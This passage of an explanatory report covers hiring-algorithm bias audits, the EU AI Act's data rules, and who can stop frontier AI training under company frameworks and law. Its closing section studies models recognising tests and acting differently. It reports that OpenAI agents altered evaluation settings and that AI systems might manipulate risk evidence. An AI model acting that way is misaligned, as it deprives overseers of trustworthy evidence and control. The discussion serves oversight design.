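- In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one, as the law requires.

Missing information about applicants was the largest problem, and it affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. If *a* people in a group applied, *s* of them were selected and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate lies between:

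s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

In the earlier example, 24 of 100 women were selected. If 50 more applicants had not stated their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 16% to 49%, and the impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.64. In the published audits that gave enough detail, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.80 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely because it assigns all the missing people to one group. When they spread those people in proportion to the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

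In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of Local Law 144 and called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that performs bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

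Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because bias appears only in the rates for a whole group and a rejected applicant sees one decision. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations proactively, to study why so few people complain, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

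WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. It now has more capacity to examine audits before anyone complains, but it would have to reverse its earlier position to do so.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

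The European Union regulates the data instead of requiring a published ratio. Article 10 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data. They must also record what they assume the data measures, which relates to the label problem described above.

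The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a CV screener trained on American applications would need further evidence before use in Portugal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the article and its timetable in July 2026. The high-risk rules, which were due to begin in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore still be using an unexamined tool years after the rules begin.

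The amendment also moved the rules on sensitive data into a new Article 4a. Developers can't compare a system's results across ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, but EU law restricts the collection of that information. Article 4a lets them use sensitive data for bias checks when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't adequate. Developers must restrict access, delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed it. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI. It already applies, so companies can begin checks before the duty takes effect.

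Data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps that condition. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a European network of digital rights groups, still argues that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards. One safeguard, Article 4a's ban on other parties accessing the sensitive data, could prevent an outside auditor from recomputing the selection rates. The auditor might instead supply the test program and receive only the totals, with a proof that the program ran correctly.

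Article 10 names no fairness measure, threshold or sample size. A company that builds a hiring tool has to supply them itself, and could require the following before release:

- The auditor draws real applications under a plan fixed in advance, and tests the tool at the cut-off that the employer will use.
- For every group with enough applicants, the whole 95% interval for the selection-rate ratio is above 0.80, including when people with no recorded group are spread in proportion to the others.
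- For smaller groups, a paired test on 1,000 CVs finds no more than a stated gap.
- The developer reports error rates wherever outcomes are known, and explains any difference between groups.

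## Who decides whether training may proceed, and by what rules

Every gate needs someone with the authority to stop the work. In the earlier example, where a false pass is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, reviewers should stop a run at any probability above 1% that it is a bad one. A developer that bears the whole cost of stopping, *C*, but only a hundredth of the harm, 0.99*C*, would use a very different threshold:

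C/(C + 0.99C) ≈ 50%

Developers also care what happens to other people, so the real difference is probably smaller. But they themselves make nearly all decisions about training, under rules they mostly wrote. Many of those rules can hold back a finished model, while far fewer can stop a training run.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), it was the first framework of its kind from an AI company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or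 deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

A footnote contained an exception to the promise to pause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. Under the broader exception in the second version, if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would press the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore always conditional, but Williams and Freund note that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

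### Version 3 and the current policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It has two lists, one of what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Safeguards already in place stayed in the first list. The second includes RAND's security level 4, which Anthropic had previously planned to reach on its own.

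Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model and the riskiest internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.

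After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The report needs approval from both bodies only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

These reports are issued on a calendar schedule, not when a training run starts, so the 17-day run in the earlier examples could begin and end between two reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development decisions, but the policy contains no test that a planned run must pass.

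It does promise delay in some circumstances, which depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
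| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally increase effective compute ninefold each year, they would have to increase it 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

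Neither of the first two promises applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a binding rule would matter most. Version 3.1 makes explicit that Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it does not require Anthropic to stop, as a gate would.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on all developers. If one company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped may lose its ability to do safety research.

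As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads and 5% if a careless one does. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 3.5%. If the careful company pauses, and the only effect is to raise the careless one's chance of leading to 80%, the overall risk rises to 4.4%.

But a pause might also persuade governments and competitors to act. Suppose this would cut the risk to 1%, and let *q* be the probability that it happens. Pausing is then the better choice if:

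q × 1% + (1 − q) × 4.4% < 3.5%

This is true when *q* is above about 26%. Much of the disagreement over version 3 concerns this number. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led to joint action, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract less attention. Anthropic's experience made it less hopeful. Its thresholds were meant to build agreement about the risks, but by its own account they mostly failed.

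One problem was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's announcement of version 3 gives biology as an example. The company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. A single company also could not achieve the highest safeguards alone. RAND describes its level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

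The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences should make the company more candid, but it also removes the pressure they were supposed to create.

### The critics' case

Williams and Freund, writing on GovAI's research blog, were critical at first but became more favourable. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but leave out the reports meant to compensate for it. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which they describe as "grading its own homework". They also argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

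They still prefer the new policy to the alternatives they consider. If the company had retained its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. Retaining the promise but using the exception would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk its models added. They conclude that it is better to be open about constraints than to retain a promise the company won't follow.

That is a good argument for candour, but a clear rule is valuable even if a company might break it. If Anthropic had trained a model in breach of a clear commitment, its employees, customers and regulators would all have known. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it can publish a report rating the risk as high, explain why it is continuing, and still comply fully.

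### A delay without a rule

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks. Its chief executive announced the delay in a sequel to Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which had argued in September that developers must improve AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to protect the weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

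Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under its old policy, so the six-week delay is some evidence that the company will accept a real setback. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is three months, the delay gives up about half of it.

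The same remark suggests that the policy did not require the delay, since a company with competitors a few months behind can hardly have clear evidence that none will soon catch up. The announcement also doesn't state which security or alignment test the company must pass by January. Outsiders will see that training has started, but they won't know whether it started because the work was finished.

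Anthropic also applied holds at two other points, one of which was release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general release of new frontier models. According to Constantin, the pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use, have improved. During a release pause, a developer can still train another model or use a finished one internally.

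The other hold applies to internal use. Lotz reports that after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The Frontier Model Forum says a closer assessment can take up to about two weeks, but the rule requires only that the time pass. The rule would be stronger if the wait ended only when testers had finished and someone had approved the results.

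Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a rule's wording. In a stock market filing on 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had said that its newest released model probably had not met it. Both statements can be true, but the promises to delay and the main requirement for outside review depend on a "highly capable" model, so it is unclear whether the company's announcement triggers either.

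### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers' frameworks also differ in how much they restrict training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) requires the company to stop development when a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and the company cannot reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) focuses on later decisions. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before outside release and, for advanced AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use.

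| Framework | What could stop training | What could hold back a release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Safeguards not ready for the next capability level, subject to the exception for competitors | The same | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A clear lead, or competitors that are all safer; otherwise the company's discretion | The same | The same two people, plus the board and trust in some cases |
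| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" capability without specified safeguards | "High" capability without adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No fixed stopping rule | An inadequate safety case | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Critical risk that the company can't reduce | High risk that it hasn't yet reduced | Senior leaders |

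OpenAI's and Meta's rules for stopping look stricter than Anthropic's current one, but they take effect only after somebody has found a dangerous ability. If a company tests only the finished model, the rule can stop the next training run but not the one that produced the ability. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. None of the five policies in the table gives anyone outside the company a vote on whether training may proceed.

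### The EU's notification duty and Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to regulating training by law. Under the AI Act, a developer that plans to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Since a developer knows the planned size of a run when it reserves the chips, the duty should usually begin before training does. If the two weeks began only at the threshold, the developer of the example run, which passes 10²⁵ operations on its fifth day and finishes on its seventeenth, could give notice after training was over.

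Notification is not a request for permission, and the developer can train while the Commission reads the notice. The substance is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the largest models and asks for two levels of testing:

- lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points during development, which the company can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access
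- a full assessment of the most serious risks, at least before the model goes on the market

Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the Code may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risks and assess them again. This applies to training as well as release, so an unacceptable result at a trigger point should stop the training run.

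However, the company itself writes and applies the criteria for what is acceptable. The measure's specific remedies also mostly concern the market, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Code gives a company up to four weeks after notification to confirm its safety framework, so a developer new to this threshold that gave notice on the day training started could finish the 17-day run before its rules were final.

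An earlier draft was more demanding and suggested milestones at every two- to fourfold rise in compute. The objection was that this would be too burdensome, as the example run illustrates. The run would need six assessments if tested at every doubling from 10²⁴ operations, or three if tested at every fourfold rise. If each took two weeks and the chips had to wait, testing would add twelve or six weeks to a 17-day run. The final text avoids most of this delay by accepting lighter tests and letting companies choose the milestones. But a company can choose few milestones, and a light test may miss an ability that appears only after further fine-tuning.

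Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act does not explicitly let it order a developer to stop training. A request to reduce risk might have the same effect if the developer had no other way to comply, but the explicit powers concern what reaches the European market. The Commission can enforce the Act against companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025.

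### American law

State laws in the United States mainly require developers to publish their plans and report problems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises three of them:

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
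| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois audit requirement is the first of its kind in a state law. Williams and Freund note that California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. These duties can reveal that a company broke its own framework, but none of them requires a regulator to approve a training run beforehand.

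At the federal level, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having companies police themselves.

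Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Unlike the other rules discussed here, it would stop training without first requiring evidence about a particular model. This avoids the problem of ambiguous tests, but makes the bill's scope depend on how it defines a precursor. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems.

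*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something between the two, a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would create a legal duty at the gate before training, but the assessment could stop a company from proceeding only if someone had the authority to reject it.

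In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to set stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm. But he rejects the assumption behind Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that being in the lead also makes competitors move faster, and that even Anthropic's practices are inadequate. Amodei acknowledges the tension. He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

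### Limits on capability

A shared limit could solve the collective-action problem, because no company would fall behind by obeying it. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which expresses the pretraining loss on a different scale.

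Engineers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, whereas most other criteria require separate tests of a checkpoint. A training gate could therefore stop the run at a perplexity that everyone agreed on in advance.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December, publishing its perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the remaining compute on reinforcement learning, which could bring gains like those from GPT-4o to o1.

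A usable agreement would need a second limit, on what happens after pretraining, such as a score on secret tests or a cap on reinforcement learning compute. It would also need a common text for measuring perplexity that is kept out of the training data, and someone other than the developer to measure it.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer needs independence, access and enough time. Anthropic's current policy covers all three, but it requires a full outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the report's redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a full review.

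Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. They should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. These conditions are sensible, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to go easy on the company. Having an outside body assign the reviewers would remove that reason.

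METR published one such review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It had a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, so readers can tell where they are relying on METR's word.

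The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. That was too late to be a gate for those models, though the review can improve later decisions. The policy is also designed so that outside review comes too late to be a gate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report. Anthropic then sends it to the board and, within a week of doing so, to outside reviewers, who have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it wants to complete outside reviews before the board considers a report, and that it may require this later.

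The EU Code calls for outside evaluators to test models before release. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives 20 working days as a reasonable time for most tests. That is longer than the example run, so a full outside evaluation can't fit within training unless the developer pauses the run. But reviewers can examine the plan and the predecessor model before training starts, then run prepared tests on checkpoints.

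Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. This could solve the problem of timing, since they can see a decision as the company makes it, but their access gives them no authority over that decision. A gate could give an outside evaluator the right to hold a run for a fixed period, such as ten working days. The developer would keep the final decision, since its board could then overrule the hold, but only by publishing its reasons.

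### When a model recognises a test

Even an independent reviewer with full access can get misleading results if the model detects the test and changes its behaviour. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better. The experiment asked the models directly, so it measured their ability to recognise a test, not how often they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

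Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A model may notice mistakes that people miss, but its verdict on its own safety should not count as independent evidence. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. OpenAI agents already interfered with tests in July 2026 by changing evaluation settings.

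Recognition reduces the amount of evidence in a clean result. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts without a failure, and the model recognises a share *r* of them and behaves well whenever it does. Only (1 − *r*)*n* attempts are informative, so the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence becomes:

p ≈ 3 / [(1 − r)n]

With 3,000 attempts, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them as tests and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, a clean result provides no evidence about its behaviour in real use, however large the test.

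Testers can estimate *r* by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also rebuild tasks from real use, with permission and with private details removed, and compare how the model behaves on these and on obviously artificial tasks. If it behaves better on the artificial tasks, reviewers should base the decision only on the realistic ones. Similar results are inconclusive, because the model may have recognised both sets as tests.

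The evaluation plan should therefore set a maximum for *r* along with the other pass marks. If the estimate of *r* exceeds it, the result is a hold, and the testers have to write better tests before the model can pass.
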